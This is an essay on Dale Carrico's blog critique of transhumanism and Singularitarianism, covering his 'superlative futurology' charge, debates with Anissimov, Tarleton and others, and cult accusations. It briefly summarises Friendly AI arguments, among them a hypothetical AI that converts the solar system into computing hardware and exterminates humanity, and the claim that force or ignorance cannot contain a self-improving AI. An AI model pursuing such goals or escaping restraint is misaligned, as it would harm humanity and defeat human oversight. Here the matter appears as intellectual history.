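# Dale Carrico's critique of Singularitarianism and "superlative futurology"

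## Who Dale Carrico is and whom the blog attacked

Dale Carrico is an American teacher of rhetoric who, from the mid-2000s, used his personal blog, Amor Mundi, to argue against people who expected technology to bring godlike intelligence, near-endless life or unlimited plenty. He mostly criticised two overlapping groups, transhumanists and Singularitarians. Transhumanists favour using technology to extend human lifespan and abilities far beyond present limits. Singularitarians hold that smarter-than-human artificial intelligence may suddenly transform the world, and that people should work now to make that transformation go well. Their main organisation was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. The Institute originally aimed to speed up the development of AI, and only afterwards made safety its central purpose.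 It later took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

Carrico called the kind of talk these groups shared "superlative futurology", or "superlativity" for short. He argued that its hopes and fears about superintelligence were religious in form, unscientific and harmful to democratic politics. He made much of that case in blog posts, during quarrels with named opponents.

### A critic from nearby

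Carrico trained in analytic philosophy and rhetoric, and taught in the Department of Rhetoric at the University of California, Berkeley, and at the San Francisco Art Institute. In a series of April 2009 posts that includes *Superlative Strategery*, he describes himself as a teacher of aesthetic and political theory who also champions consensus science (the findings on which working scientists broadly agree) and more public money for research. The name of his blog, Amor Mundi, is Latin for "love of the world" and was the personal motto of the political philosopher Hannah Arendt. By "world" Arendt meant the things and public affairs that people make and hold in common, and she compared it to a table, which both joins and separates the people sitting around it. Carrico uses "worldly" similarly, as praise for problems that people have to settle together.

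From 2004 to 2008 Carrico was also a fellow of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank close to transhumanism, according to the author's note to his *A Superlative Schema of Critiques of Transcendentalized Technology* (2007). The IEET republished that essay, which attacks beliefs common in circles close to the institute. It also ran a rebuttal by the transhumanist Giulio Prisco, and Carrico replied on Amor Mundi in *Giulio Prisco's Defense of Superlative Nonsense* (2007). In another Amor Mundi post that autumn (2007), he counted transhumanists such as James Hughes, a democratic socialist, among his friends and colleagues. The transhumanist Lincoln Cannon, in *A Non-Superlative Disagreement on Human Finitude* (2008), called Carrico better acquainted with the ideology than any other antagonist he knew of.

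Carrico and the transhumanists largely agreed on one point, that people should be free to change their own bodies. In Amor Mundi's *A Superlative Schema* (2007), he extended the politics of reproductive choice to experimental medicine, arguing that people who know the facts and act without duress should be free to use treatments that take them away from the norm. He called this position "technoprogressive" and made it part of a wider programme of universal healthcare, public investment and a guaranteed basic income. He argued that a basic income was right in itself, would protect people from exploitation, and would pay them to take part in peer-to-peer networks, where people write, edit, criticise and organise without a hierarchy.

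Carrico's *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains* (2013), an essay in the journal *Existenz*, also criticises the transhumanists' usual opponents, the "bioconservatives" who would ban safe and wanted treatments to protect a supposedly natural human being. Carrico argues that transhumanists and bioconservatives both let a self-appointed elite decide what a proper human is. He also rejects the choice between being for and against technology, because he thinks there is no such thing as technology in general, only particular devices and techniques. Each has its own drawbacks, winners and losers, and some develop faster and faster while others stall or vanish.

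### The people under attack

In October 2007 Carrico estimated that, after more than twenty years of effort, organised transhumanism had no more than a few thousand members, mostly white middle-class men from North America and Europe. Hughes, writing from inside the movement, had already traced it to affluent, white, male American internet culture in an abstract that Yudkowsky quoted in *Re: The Politics of Transhumanism* (2002). Hughes described its usual politics as militant libertarianism but added that its members were becoming more diverse.

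Carrico and the transhumanists he criticized disagreed about what transhumanists wanted. Michael Anissimov, whom Carrico identified as a director of the Singularity Institute, said in October 2007 that they wanted longer, healthier lives and a higher standard of living, and that most had no strong attachment to any particular outcome. Carrico replied that hundreds of millions of people would agree with those goals. Since so few of them joined the movement, he argued, it must stand for something more specific, which he thought he could identify. Less than two years later, Anissimov gave him some evidence. In a passage that Carrico answered on Amor Mundi (2009), Anissimov embraced Carrico's mocking list, "superlongevity, superintelligence, and superabundance", as a perfect summary of what transhumanists want and need. Not all transhumanists accepted that summary. In *Non-Superlative Religious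 Ideologies* (2009), Cannon agreed with Carrico that superlativity was nonsensical and harmful in practice but denied that transhumanism depended on it.

The Singularity Institute had a narrower aim, and Yudkowsky set it out in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which the Institute published in June 2001. "Friendly AI" there means AI that acts to benefit humans and does not harm them, from the point at which it can make real-world plans in pursuit of goals and at every level of ability beyond that. Yudkowsky argued that an AI that can improve itself, add hardware and run on transistors far faster than neurons might pass the human level and keep going, quickly by human standards. Its designers therefore cannot rely on the AI being unintelligent or believing something false to keep it safe, because such measures may work for a while and then fail completely. Nor should they count on being able to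 restrain it by force. They have to get its goals right, and Yudkowsky held that the future of humanity depended on whether they did.

"Friendly" refers to outward behaviour, and a Friendly AI need not copy the human instinct for friendship. Yudkowsky admitted that twenty futurists would give twenty different accounts of the right behaviour, and tried to reduce the disagreement with an example. Two parties on a planet fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents, so a Friendly traffic controller finds out which side causes fewer and sends the cars there. He also considered a harder case, in which an AI told to solve a mathematical problem turns the whole solar system into computing hardware and exterminates humanity in the process. He replied that everyone who hears that story knows the result is unfriendly. In his view, the knowledge behind that judgement already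 exists in human heads, and an AI that fully understood it might need no compromises in its design.

Yudkowsky's views on policy and timing were also far from Carrico's outlook. The policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI* marks regulation and relinquishment (giving up the technology) with a minus sign and selective support with a plus. Yudkowsky also expected the Singularity soon. In a 2001 mailing-list post, *Re: Posthuman Politics*, he estimated its date as a curve that peaked in 2008–2010, when no Singularity occurred, and fell below 5% at 2005 and at 2020. The estimate assumed that world events went on more or less as usual and that a Singularity Institute existed.

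By the autumn of 2007 the Institute was publicly defending its work on moral grounds. Anissimov told Carrico that its people worked towards a Friendly "seed AGI" because they saw it as a high moral priority. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a human's, and a "seed" is a first version that can improve itself. Anissimov argued that if superintelligence came, people had a duty to make it as likely as possible that it would care about humanity as a whole. He pointed to the few thousand Europeans who had enslaved populations of millions with only somewhat better technology. A pseudonymous supporter, commenting on Amor Mundi's *Superlative Summary* (2007), made more modest claims for the Institute. The supporter thought it had a real chance only if it attracted a large share of the world's best minds on the subject, which would make Yudkowsky's own later contributions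 relatively unimportant. The supporter added that the Institute's published research might also lead future corporate or military projects to take safety seriously.

Carrico answered Anissimov in *Debating Singularitarians*, a post of 29 October 2007, by asking for a definition of "Friendly seed AGI" in a sentence or two, and then for a definition of "intelligence". He did not deny that software could do catastrophic harm. He considered malicious programs, automated weapons and surveillance real problems, and argued that anyone who feared a hostile machine should campaign against secret military budgets and for international conventions on automated weapons.

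### From the first essay to 2016

The critique began with "Transformation Not Transcendence", an essay that Carrico said in October 2007 he had written "a few years ago". As he later quoted it, the essay argued that any "posthuman" condition would be as finite as the human one, so people would never outgrow their need for one another. It also made the comparison with the attributes of God that much of his later writing depends on.

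The main burst of posts came in the autumn of 2007. *More on Superlativity (The Exchange Continues)* (2007), posted on Amor Mundi on 7 September, continued an argument already under way with Anissimov, who had recommended a short text that sorts attitudes to technology into four types. The fourth, that technology will lead to extreme outcomes, good or bad, fits the Institute's view of the stakes. In October the posts came almost daily, and many grew out of comment threads. On 23 October the physicist Richard Jones, who advised a British research council on nanotechnology, joined in on his own blog. He complained that superlative talk skips the near-term effects of a new technology and goes straight to its most radical projection, which leaves nothing for democratic discussion to decide. Carrico published his schema on 26 October.

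Carrico's tone was part of the quarrel. He regularly called the organised groups the "Robot Cult", and one of the 2009 posts calls Yudkowsky an "atrocity exhibition". In Amor Mundi's *Superlative Church* (2007), Prisco protests that he had only ever objected to insulting language, and Carrico calls that disingenuous. The P2P Foundation's *The political critique of superlativism*, a sympathetic introduction to Carrico's work, acknowledges that his harsh style makes transhumanists revile him, but calls his arguments valid and important.

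Yudkowsky appears in these posts mostly as a target. On 31 October 2007, Carrico wrote that in a recent set of exchanges between them, the "would-be Singularitarian guru" had seemed to imagine himself a latter-day George Orwell. Only Carrico's account survives, and it quotes nothing that Yudkowsky wrote, so it is evidence only of how Carrico took the exchanges. The two did not go on to argue regularly. In *From Future Shock to Future Fatigue*, posted on Amor Mundi in January 2008, Carrico called Anissimov a welcome commenter and said of Yudkowsky, "not so much".

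In his 2009 posts, Carrico covered the same topics with more emphasis on scientific standing, and told the futurists to look at how rarely their heroes were cited by scientists. His 2013 *Existenz* essay is the most orderly statement of the critique. It draws seven distinctions, including one between "futurity", the openness of the present to many outcomes, and "The Future", a single outcome that one group has imagined and wants to impose on everyone else. Carrico was still posting on these themes in 2016.

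### Mainstream and superlative futurology

Another of the seven distinctions explains why Carrico spent so many years criticizing groups he thought ridiculous. He used "mainstream futurology" to mean the trend forecasting and technology promotion found in World Bank reports, think-tank papers, boardroom presentations, TED talks and advertising. He thought little of it as knowledge. In his view, a "trend" is a story that someone tells in hindsight and then passes off as a force. He considered a "scenario" to be science fiction without the plot or characters, and thought it reduced political choice to a few options chosen by established powers.

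Superlative futurology inflates ordinary public concerns. It turns worries about network security and usable software into the project of building a superintelligence. It turns medical research and access to healthcare into the conquest of ageing, or a plan to copy minds into computers. It turns the question of how a society provides for its members into a promise that nanotechnology will make everything abundant, so that nobody needs to argue over how to divide it. Mainstream forecasters offer investors a quick profit or customers younger skin, while superlative futurists offer personal escape from human limits, often through a membership organisation with a revered leader.

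Carrico insisted that the two kinds of futurology have much in common. Both simplify and exaggerate, and he saw an "absolute continuity" between advertisements for anti-ageing cream and the hope of living on as a digital copy. Their claims therefore differ in degree. The superlative groups stand out more clearly in how they organise, around shared belief in one imagined future. Carrico considered both kinds dangerous. In April 2009 he wrote that he was interested in the harm superlative futurology did to public deliberation and democracy, and in the deeper and more widespread "corporate-militarist" futurology of which the "Robot Cultists" were an extreme symptom.

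*Why Pay Attention to Marginal Techno Discourses?*, posted on Amor Mundi on 31 October 2007, gives Carrico's reasons for studying the fringe. One is that its ideas suit people who already hold power, because talk of superintelligence favours experts over public deliberation and technical fixes over social reform, and treats progress as a contest between companies and armies. Officials and executives can borrow milder versions of these ideas, even if the source would embarrass them. The other reason is that an extreme version of an idea shows plainly what the milder versions take for granted. He thought free-market politics, for example, was easiest to understand from the novelist Ayn Rand and the anarchist economist David Friedman, although the officials who carry it out may never have read either. He had likewise seen the Extropians, a libertarian transhumanist group of the 1990s, as a concentrated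 form of the dot-com boom's optimism.

These reasons need different evidence. The claim that the fringe lends ideas to the powerful requires examples of ideas the powerful have borrowed. The P2P Foundation's *The necessary critique of transhumanism* quotes Carrico as claiming that the fringe has a "disproportionate" influence on public deliberation, but the 2007 post names no law, budget or company that took anything from transhumanists. The 2013 essay comes closer when it says that US senators quote futurologists on lengthening lives to justify a higher retirement age, but it does not name a senator. The symptom argument requires only a shared assumption, and the essay has a better example of that: the head of Exxon Mobil had called climate change an engineering problem with an engineering solution. Carrico saw this as the same faith he found among the Singularitarians, that technology will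 deliver the answer whatever anyone decides in politics.

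## The claim that superintelligence is a religious hope, not a technical goal

In *Still More on Superlativity* (2007), a reply to Nick Tarleton, a Singularitarian who had questioned his argument, Carrico wrote that few people would deny that technology brings "big, sweeping, radical change". He used "superlative" to mean talk that gives technology "a kind of autonomy" and "a kind of sublime significance", so his objection was not that futurists expected too much change.

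People treat technology as autonomous when they speak as if it advanced by itself and nobody had to pay for it, test it, regulate it or fight over it. They give it sublime significance when they look to it for what others find in religion, such as relief from alienation or a connection to something larger than their own lives. Carrico thought such talk also tends to go with uncritical belief, a craving for authority, and contempt for the body and for the way other people live.

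So a forecast can be enormous without being superlative. Carrico said in the same post that superlative outcomes "are not achievable at all", because they aim at the transcendental. But if someone built a machine far cleverer than any person, it would have costs and limits like everything else in the world, so it would not be superlative in Carrico's sense and would not prove him wrong. His claim is therefore true by definition, and we can't infer from it what engineers can build.

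### The attributes of God

Carrico set out the comparison with religion as a scheme of three rows.

| Attribute of God | Technological version | Ordinary work it draws on |
|---|---|---|
| Omniscience | Superintelligence | Science and other tested knowledge; network security and usable software |
| Omnipotence | Supercapacitation (vastly greater abilities, often meaning a vastly longer life) | Medical research and access to healthcare |
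| Omnibenevolence | Superabundance | Public investment, private enterprise and general welfare |

The right-hand column combines the terms from the 2007 version on Carrico's blog, Amor Mundi, with examples from his 2013 essay. In the IEET version, omnipotence becomes "superlongevity". The blog version uses the broader "supercapacitation", but the comments beneath it still discuss superlongevity, so Carrico probably changed the post after readers replied.

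According to Carrico, each technological hope gets its emotional appeal from an attribute of God and its practical meaning from ordinary work, which believers then disown. The promise of a vastly longer life makes sense to people because doctors already treat particular illnesses, but it excites them because it sounds like an escape from death. He compared this to the way a child who cannot imagine an infinite God pictures an old man with a long beard in a stone chair.

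Anne Corwin, a commenter who called herself a transhumanist only loosely, found much of Carrico's scheme persuasive but doubted that long life matched omnipotence. She pointed out that someone who lives a very long time can still be crushed by a truck. Carrico replied that he was proposing "correlations, definitely not perfect parallelisms", and that superlongevity stood in for a wish to be all-powerful much as the bearded man stands in for God.

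Omnibenevolence matches abundance even more loosely, since benevolence is about what someone wants, not how much there is. The futurists did have a project for making a powerful being good, called Friendly AI, but in 2013 Carrico listed it under omniscience.

### Whether the aims contradict themselves

Carrico's oldest argument starts from a problem in theology, which is that theologians have never comfortably reconciled God's omnipotence, omniscience and perfect goodness. A God who can do anything would seem unable to know everything in advance, and it is hard to call God wholly good if he knows of every horror and could prevent it. If superlative futurists want to achieve the same attributes through technology, their goal is self-contradictory.

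Carrico's argument is weakest in its step from God to technology. He himself granted that no technology could deliver unlimited powers, and the case for superintelligence did not require them. The *Superintelligence FAQ*, a later introduction for beginners, describes a superintelligence as "a mind that is much more intelligent than any human". Such a mind need not know everything, just as a car can outrun every human without being infinitely fast.

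A commenter on Amor Mundi, signing as "Utilitarian", made a similar point about self-improvement. An AI might reach a stage at which each improvement speeds up the next, but the commenter saw nothing transcendental in such "rapid positive feedback". The commenter fully agreed with Carrico that literal immortality and a literal "post-scarcity economy" were radically unlikely in the universe as we know it. Carrico's argument does succeed against anyone who means those words literally.

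Carrico's remaining claim is that people who ask for longer lives and cleverer machines secretly want to be gods. But in a post that Carrico answered on Amor Mundi, Anissimov denied that most transhumanists were strongly attached to any particular outcome, and he advised any who were to drop the attachment at once. He defined transhumanists by their wish to use technology to make a much wider range of bodily forms possible.

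Carrico answered by pointing out how few people had joined the movement and by discussing Marc Stiegler's short story "The Gentle Seduction" (1989), which he said held a special place in the transhumanist imagination. In the story Jack, who works with computers, explains the Singularity to a woman who works with trees. He says technology will change so fast that people will face problems they cannot even imagine, and then he looks deeply tranquil. Carrico thought any sensible person would look worried. He concluded that Jack did not find the future unimaginable, because he had the details ready. Jack says the woman will be immortal and will talk to her computer through a headband. If she likes, she can have her own asteroid, rebuilt into mansions by molecule-sized machines from a spaceship no bigger than a Coke can. Later in the story, the characters get their progress from catalogues, and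 the woman eventually gives up having a body.

Carrico found the same package of robots, AI, nanotechnology and digital immortality in popular books from the following years, and remarked that this vision of incomprehensible transformation had itself changed little. The physicist Richard Jones similarly thought that transhumanists imagined too little rather than too much, because they had "just one fixed vision" and could not conceive of the many other ways things might go.

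This is good evidence of shared imagery, and Anissimov's embrace of all three superlative aims less than two years later counts in Carrico's favour. It is weaker evidence of what most transhumanists believed. Carrico teased Anissimov for claiming to speak for a majority without having counted, but Carrico had not counted either. Some Singularitarians would also have refused to accept a story as a statement of their views. In January 2008 Amor Mundi carried a reader's remark that hard-core futurists had begun to dismiss fiction as an "irrational" way to reason about the future.

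Some of Carrico's opponents questioned what his claim about motive would prove, even if it were true. "Utilitarian" observed that people take homeopathic remedies and antibiotics for similar reasons, so the motive cannot show which of them works. Tarleton accepted that ideas which sound religious are usually false, but added that "reality is under no obligation to always conform" to that rule. Utopia or Dystopia's *The Revenge of the Pagans* describes pointing out to singularitarians how closely their hopes resemble popular Christianity, and most often hearing "who cares?" in response. That response dismisses the resemblance too quickly. People who badly want something to be true often check it carelessly, so the resemblance is a reason to examine the forecast more closely, though it cannot replace that examination.

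### What "intelligence" means

Carrico thought that nobody could yet estimate the chance of building superintelligence, because it was unclear what would count as having built it. The Singularitarians had not defined "intelligence" to the satisfaction of outsiders in the relevant fields. In the comments on Amor Mundi, he therefore declined to discuss whether superintelligence was possible, or when it might arrive, until its advocates persuaded him that they knew what "intelligent" meant.

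When Anissimov wrote of minds "substantially smarter" than the smartest humans, Carrico asked in what way they would be smarter, how many dimensions smartness has, how these relate to one another, and what having a body contributes. He also thought a greater intelligence already existed wherever people cooperate freely over networks, and wondered why Singularitarians took so little interest in it. In 2013 he added that AI's champions tended to overlook the intuitive, social, bodily and historical sides of human intelligence, and likened the brain to a gland rather than a computer. He held that human intelligence is entirely natural, and that one could believe this and still doubt that AI would succeed.

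In a 2004 mailing-list message, Yudkowsky had defined intelligence as "the power to know more accurately and choose between futures", and one of Carrico's allies quoted this in that Amor Mundi thread. On this account, an intelligent system forms accurate beliefs and uses them to steer events towards the outcomes it ranks highest. Carrico was still right that the word was vague. The definition is clear enough to argue with, but it gives no scale for comparing, say, a mathematician with a diplomat. Comparison with humans does not give one either. In the usual story of AI, as Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* tells it, machines start out inferior to humans, then match them, then exceed them. That orders the stages but does not specify what the machines are better at.

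People can still ask narrower questions. Tarleton asked how likely it was that a small group with modest resources could develop AGI, or nanotechnology that builds things molecule by molecule, powerful enough to give the group a significant advantage over the rest of the world. This question is about what a machine could do for its owners, so it has an answer even if people disagree about the nature of intelligence.

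Carrico also did not keep to his refusal. In the same Amor Mundi thread, "Utilitarian" compared the chance that computer viruses might evolve into advanced AI on the internet with the chance that programmers might build it on purpose. Carrico judged both "sufficiently close to zero probability" that arguing over which was more likely was a waste of time. This is an estimate of feasibility, and he gave no technical argument for it.

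### Whether technology is accelerating

Supporters of the Singularity wanted to discuss it early because, as the blog Transhuman Goodness argued, people get less and less warning of what is coming if technological change is accelerating. A thousand years ago, technology changed so slowly that people had ample warning of anything even moderately new. The blog compared transhumanists to the lookout in a ship's crow's nest, and said the crew should make contingency plans even though there was a good chance that the lookout was wrong.

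In his October 2007 answer on Amor Mundi, Carrico rejected the premise that technology is accelerating, because he did not believe there was such a thing as technology in general that could speed up. He thought that talk of acceleration persuades people by making an outcome look inevitable, when the outcome depends on who pays for research, who tests and regulates it, and who wins the political fights over it.

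His 2013 essay applies this to Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip had been doubling roughly every two years. Carrico accused futurists of treating it as a "destiny engine" that would produce AI, then human-level AI, then superhuman AI, whether or not their ideas about intelligence made sense. He wrote that if those ideas were as wrong as they seemed to him, Moore's Law was no more likely to produce a superintelligence than a growing pile of sand or abacuses.

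Carrico is persuasive when he criticises claims of inevitability. In 2009 Anissimov called the three superlative aims "seemingly inevitable" so long as civilisation kept progressing and avoided blowing itself up or falling under a fundamentalist dictatorship. In *Problems of Transhumanism* (2010), James Hughes, himself a transhumanist, traced the belief in inevitable progress to the Christian expectation of the Kingdom of Heaven on Earth, and wrote that the scientific worldview supports only uncertainty.

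Carrico's point has much less force against a forecast about AI in particular. Moore's Law describes one kind of device, so it does not matter here whether technology in general exists. Carrico also granted that some lines of research seemed to be accelerating "for now", and a forecaster of superintelligence needs only a few of them to accelerate, such as computing and AI itself. His remaining argument, about abacuses, raises the technical question of whether extra computing power helps to produce intelligence, and the record of AI since 2013 bears directly on that question.

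Carrico mocked the crow's-nest argument by imagining a Professor Zed who, in an underground jungle laboratory, is about to release a "goofog" that could kill a billion people. By the argument's logic, even a 5% chance of this would justify giving a billion dollars to an institute for stamping out goofog. If a billion deaths do not persuade the donor, the institute can raise the number to two billion, or five. This is a fair objection to anyone who argues from the size of a disaster alone. But to apply it to work on AI safety, Carrico needed to show that AI was as arbitrary a danger as goofog. To show that, he would have had to compare the evidence for each.

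### The dilemma of 2009

When Anissimov embraced the three superlative aims, Carrico replied that they were not really goals, because a goal affects what a person does next. He thought that wanting to live for thousands of years in a robot body affects only which group a person belongs to, and he compared such wishes to resolving to pray for guidance or to be worthy of Paradise.

Carrico then argued that if the three aims simply meant better healthcare, software and manufacturing, hardly anyone opposed them, so nobody needed to join a movement to support them. If they meant some project at odds with the work that doctors, programmers and engineers were already doing, Anissimov could not claim the authority of science for them. Carrico added that the promise of a future superintelligence doesn't help a programmer fix a security hole. He even thought that the promise did damage, because loose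 talk of artificial intelligence had inspired frustrating software that makes decisions for its users.

These are not the only options. People can approve of something and still spend almost nothing on it. In the 2007 thread on Amor Mundi, "Utilitarian" had already mentioned that cancer and HIV activists had reshaped research priorities, and that asteroid monitoring had developed slowly because funders waited for too much certainty. Although nobody wants asteroid impacts, people still had to campaign for the telescopes. A project can also lie outside current research without contradicting it. Carrico would have answered that no scientific consensus had formed around the futurists' projects, but that is a separate argument about who counts as an authority.

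Venkatesh Rao returned to this subject in a 2021 thread, *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism*, where he accused believers in AGI of a motte-and-bailey, which means making a bold claim (the bailey), retreating under criticism to a modest one that is easy to defend (the motte), and later returning to the bold claim as if it had survived. Rao called AGI the leap of faith that "a series of mottes will converge to a bailey". This frames the disagreement better than Carrico's dilemma did. Whether modest advances in software add up to something superhuman depends on how AI develops. If they do, ordinary research and the superlative aim are earlier and later stages of the same work.

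### Leaving feasibility aside

Tarleton had pressed this point from the start. In his comment on Carrico's post of September 2007, he accepted that a critic may study how people talk, but argued that the technical questions "are still there", whatever the critic concludes about the people who raise them. It seemed to him that Carrico was calling superintelligence not urgent without having considered how likely it was. If it had a real chance of arriving within a few decades and would transform the world, he argued, society ought to give it far more thought than it did, which was almost none. He answered Carrico's emphasis on politics by arguing that large social forces matter most for a technology that only states and huge companies can afford, and less for one that a few skilled people could develop by themselves.

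Carrico replied that Singularitarian talk mattered mainly for its effects in the present. Singularitarians had little chance of bringing about the future they imagined, he wrote, but their images and assumptions could affect how people thought about technology now, and he believed this influence was almost always terrible. It replaced complicated problems with simple ones, used hype to sell goods and fear to sell militarism, and encouraged contempt for ordinary people's ability to decide things for themselves. In his view, every demand for a "technical" debate drew attention away from these effects and towards a distant future. He conceded that Singularitarians could be ingenious at calculating the odds, but said the same of monks debating how many angels fit on a pinhead. He still held this position in Amor Mundi (2009), where he told his opponents that they had "not earned the right" to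 a technical discussion, because pining for an escape from mortality is not like debating how to land a rocket on the Moon or cure polio.

He was partly right, because a forecast can be correct and still do harm by the way people use it. If talk of superintelligence helps a general win a secret budget, that budget exists whether or not superintelligence ever arrives, and a student of rhetoric is well placed to trace the connection. But Carrico also said that such talk distracts people from more urgent problems, and nobody can rank problems by urgency without some view of how likely each one is. His belief that a small group could not bring about such an outcome on its own was also a prediction about how people develop technology. He had agreed with Tarleton that the sudden shifts in power that new technology sometimes causes were "very important indeed". Tarleton replied that this was the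 core of what Singularitarians were saying, and that the remaining disagreement was over which shifts to expect.

Ten years later the blogger Scott Alexander made the complaint more angrily, about a different author. His Slate Star Codex post *In Favor Of Futurism Being About The Future* (2017) responds to "Know Thy Futurist", a *Boston Review* essay that sorts futurists into four groups by whether they are optimists and whether they believe in a singularity. Alexander objected that the essay described each group's race, sex, wealth and supposed sexual insecurities, but never argued about whether a singularity would happen or whether the future would be good or bad. The essay also said that for the average person a singularity would be no different from a world in which automated decisions already work against them, and Alexander answered that the average person would be dead after a bad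 singularity.

Carrico shared some of these habits. He counted the white middle-class men in the movement and called it a "Robot Cult", which is a judgement on people. But he also argued that its aims were incoherent, its key term undefined and its idea of acceleration confused. Believers can answer those arguments, and several did. Carrico does reasonably well by the standard Alexander applied to a talk by another critic, Maciej Ceglowski. Alexander complained that about half the talk consisted of similar judgements on people, but added that half a real argument was starting to look pretty good.

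Alexander's essay also offers the Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI as a counterexample to the charge of distraction. Its organisers were mainly people interested in far-off superintelligence, but they invited leading experts on algorithmic bias, gave the subject plenty of time, and had the participants sign principles that called for more work on both near-term and long-term problems.

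## The charges of cult behaviour and hostility to democracy

When Carrico called transhumanist groups a "Robot Cult", he could mean that they behaved like a sect, that working scientists did not take them seriously, or that they were bad for democracy. He often made all three accusations in one paragraph, but each needs different evidence, and one can be true of a group even if the others are not.

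### Gurus and believers

Unlike most people with an opinion about AI, Transhumanists and Singularitarians named themselves after their views. In October 2007 Carrico argued on Amor Mundi that such people identify with an imagined future and turn away from anyone who might stand in its way. He listed their names for outsiders, including "Luddites" and "Deathists". In 2013 he pointed out that many Transhumanists and Singularitarians also paid dues to membership organisations. On this account, members who change their minds also lose their community.

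In the 2013 essay, Carrico noted that what a critic offers as close reading may feel like hate speech to a member. He also thought that an author's affiliations mattered when reading futurist writing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and the IEET before becoming director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Carrico found much of Bostrom's work interesting, but asked whether it also served to promote those organisations. Readers can reasonably want to know this, as they would want to know who paid for a drug trial, but they would still need to judge the work itself.

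Carrico was an atheist, but he did not object to faith as such. In 2009 he wrote that he disapproved of religiosity only when it "pretends to scientificity", and of morality only when it tries to override politics. He loved science fiction, and said he would have had no complaint about the futurists if they had offered their ideas as poetry. He had given much the same answer in 2007 to Roko, the blogger behind Transhuman Goodness. In a post titled "Imagination Is Banned", Roko had accused critics like Carrico of wanting to stop people's imaginations from running wild. Carrico replied on Amor Mundi that he had no power to ban anything and did not want such power. He said Roko was free to be a poet, but that poets could not expect him to treat them as policy experts, or as priests who had earned a collection plate.

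Carrico added that only "the faithful" experience criticism as censorship, which helps explain why he responded so curtly to Giulio Prisco's complaint about insulting language. He was right that tolerating a belief does not mean sparing it from criticism. But a person can accept criticism and still dislike being called a cultist, and if every objection to the word "cult" counts as evidence of cult behaviour, nobody can rebut the charge.

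One of Carrico's allies suggested a fairer test in the comments that autumn, taken from Joel Kramer and Diana Alstad's book *The Guru Papers*, which defines a cult as a group whose leader is unchallengeable and considered infallible. "Utilitarian", the pseudonymous commenter who had questioned Carrico's argument about motives, replied that no single guru fitted the description. The movement's leading figures included the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Ben Goertzel, Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and they criticised one another's ideas. "Utilitarian" admitted that Kurzweil, Goertzel and Yudkowsky had some far too uncritical fans, but also called ridiculous Goertzel's claim that about $5 million might be enough to create a Singularity. "Utilitarian" argued that the likeness to religion settled nothing, so critics still had to analyse the substance of the claims.

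That clears the movement as a whole, but not each group within it, since a movement made up of small sects with rival leaders would pass the same test. The evidence about Yudkowsky's own circle is mixed. Anissimov told Carrico in 2009 that at seventeen he had seen Yudkowsky as a guru figure, but that after meeting him he came to think of him as a normal human being and openly disagreed with him on a number of issues.

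In 2012 Richard Loosemore, a college teacher of mathematics and physics who also wrote about AGI, called the Institute "cult-like" and said that Yudkowsky had banned him from a mailing list in 2006 after he raised technical objections. One participant who had seen many of the emails agreed that Yudkowsky had dismissed Loosemore's arguments without addressing them, while another thought that neither man had behaved well. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Institute, replied that he had strongly disagreed with Yudkowsky on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, and that its readers had voted his comments up. Loosemore was responding to a critique by Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who argued against funding the Institute by disputing its technical case and its record. Carrico had refused to have that kind of discussion.

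The clearest report of enforced belief concerns cryonics, the freezing of dead bodies in the hope of reviving them. Mike Darwin, a long-standing cryonicist, wrote in 2011 that cryonics organisations had "systematically purged" people who did not share a utopian view of nanotechnology and the future, partly because doubt was bad for sales. A commenter quoted Darwin beneath a blog post at The New Atlantis, an American journal critical of transhumanism. In the same thread, another commenter argued that virtually all online transhumanists depended on the belief in AI, but a cryonicist then called that belief a delusion.

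The post praised one of Carrico's attacks as "pretty much spot-on" but judged the cult comparison "not entirely wrong, but mostly". It also warned that constant talk of "Robot Cultists" made Carrico sound as insular as his targets. Its judgement of the cult comparison is fair. Some people in these circles treated a leader as a guru, and some organisations seem to have punished dissent, but the movement had too many quarrelling factions for the label to fit it as a whole.

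### Scientific standing

In 2009 Anissimov pointed to the Singularity Institute and the SENS Foundation, which works on reversing ageing, as leaders in achieving the superlative aims. Carrico answered that nobody outside the movement would call Yudkowsky a leader in any scientific field. He said the same of Aubrey de Grey, the best-known campaigner against ageing, and Eric Drexler, who popularised the idea of building things molecule by molecule. He said that serious peer-reviewed publications did not cite them and that their projects had no serious grant money. He allowed that de Grey, Drexler and Bostrom often had interesting things to say. But he compared Drexler and de Grey to films like *Ben Hur*, which may inspire a student to take up ancient history but which historians do not mistake for their own work.

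The physicist Richard Jones gave Carrico some support. He wrote in 2007 that transhumanists did not realise how few informed people outside their circles found the full version of molecular manufacturing plausible. He was more careful about AGI, which he thought would need conceptual breakthroughs "whose nature or timing simply cannot be predicted". This is weaker support than Carrico wanted, because a breakthrough with unpredictable timing could come soon.

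Roko defended unfashionable ideas by appealing to physics. The ideas that time is not absolute and that an atom can be in two places at once sound silly but turned out to be true, and Roko claimed to have been trained as a mathematician and scientist not to dismiss such ideas without thought. Carrico retorted on Amor Mundi that the futurists all seemed to think they were Einstein, Tesla and the Wright brothers, and that he had spent years writing about ideas he had supposedly dismissed in a moment. Carrico had the better of this exchange, because physicists accept relativity on the strength of experiments, and many other ideas that sounded silly turned out to be wrong.

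"Utilitarian" had a better defence. The commenter agreed that many transhumanists gave too little weight to mainstream scepticism about near-term AI and life extension, but claimed to have allowed for this by adopting more cautious estimates than most, because of AI's history and the mixed opinions of computer scientists. "Utilitarian" did not think society should wait for agreement before looking into a danger, and cited the slow start of asteroid monitoring. Climate science has a similar history. Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 how changes in carbon dioxide would alter the Earth's temperature, most of a century before climate scientists agreed that people were warming the planet.

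A lack of consensus does not show whether a warning is false or early, because false alarms and early warnings both lack it. The warnings about asteroids and carbon dioxide differed in that outsiders could check them. Astronomers could count the objects that cross the Earth's orbit, and other scientists could redo Arrhenius's calculations. In 2007 the Singularity Institute had an argument that outsiders could follow but very little that they could measure, and a scientist could reasonably hold that against it.

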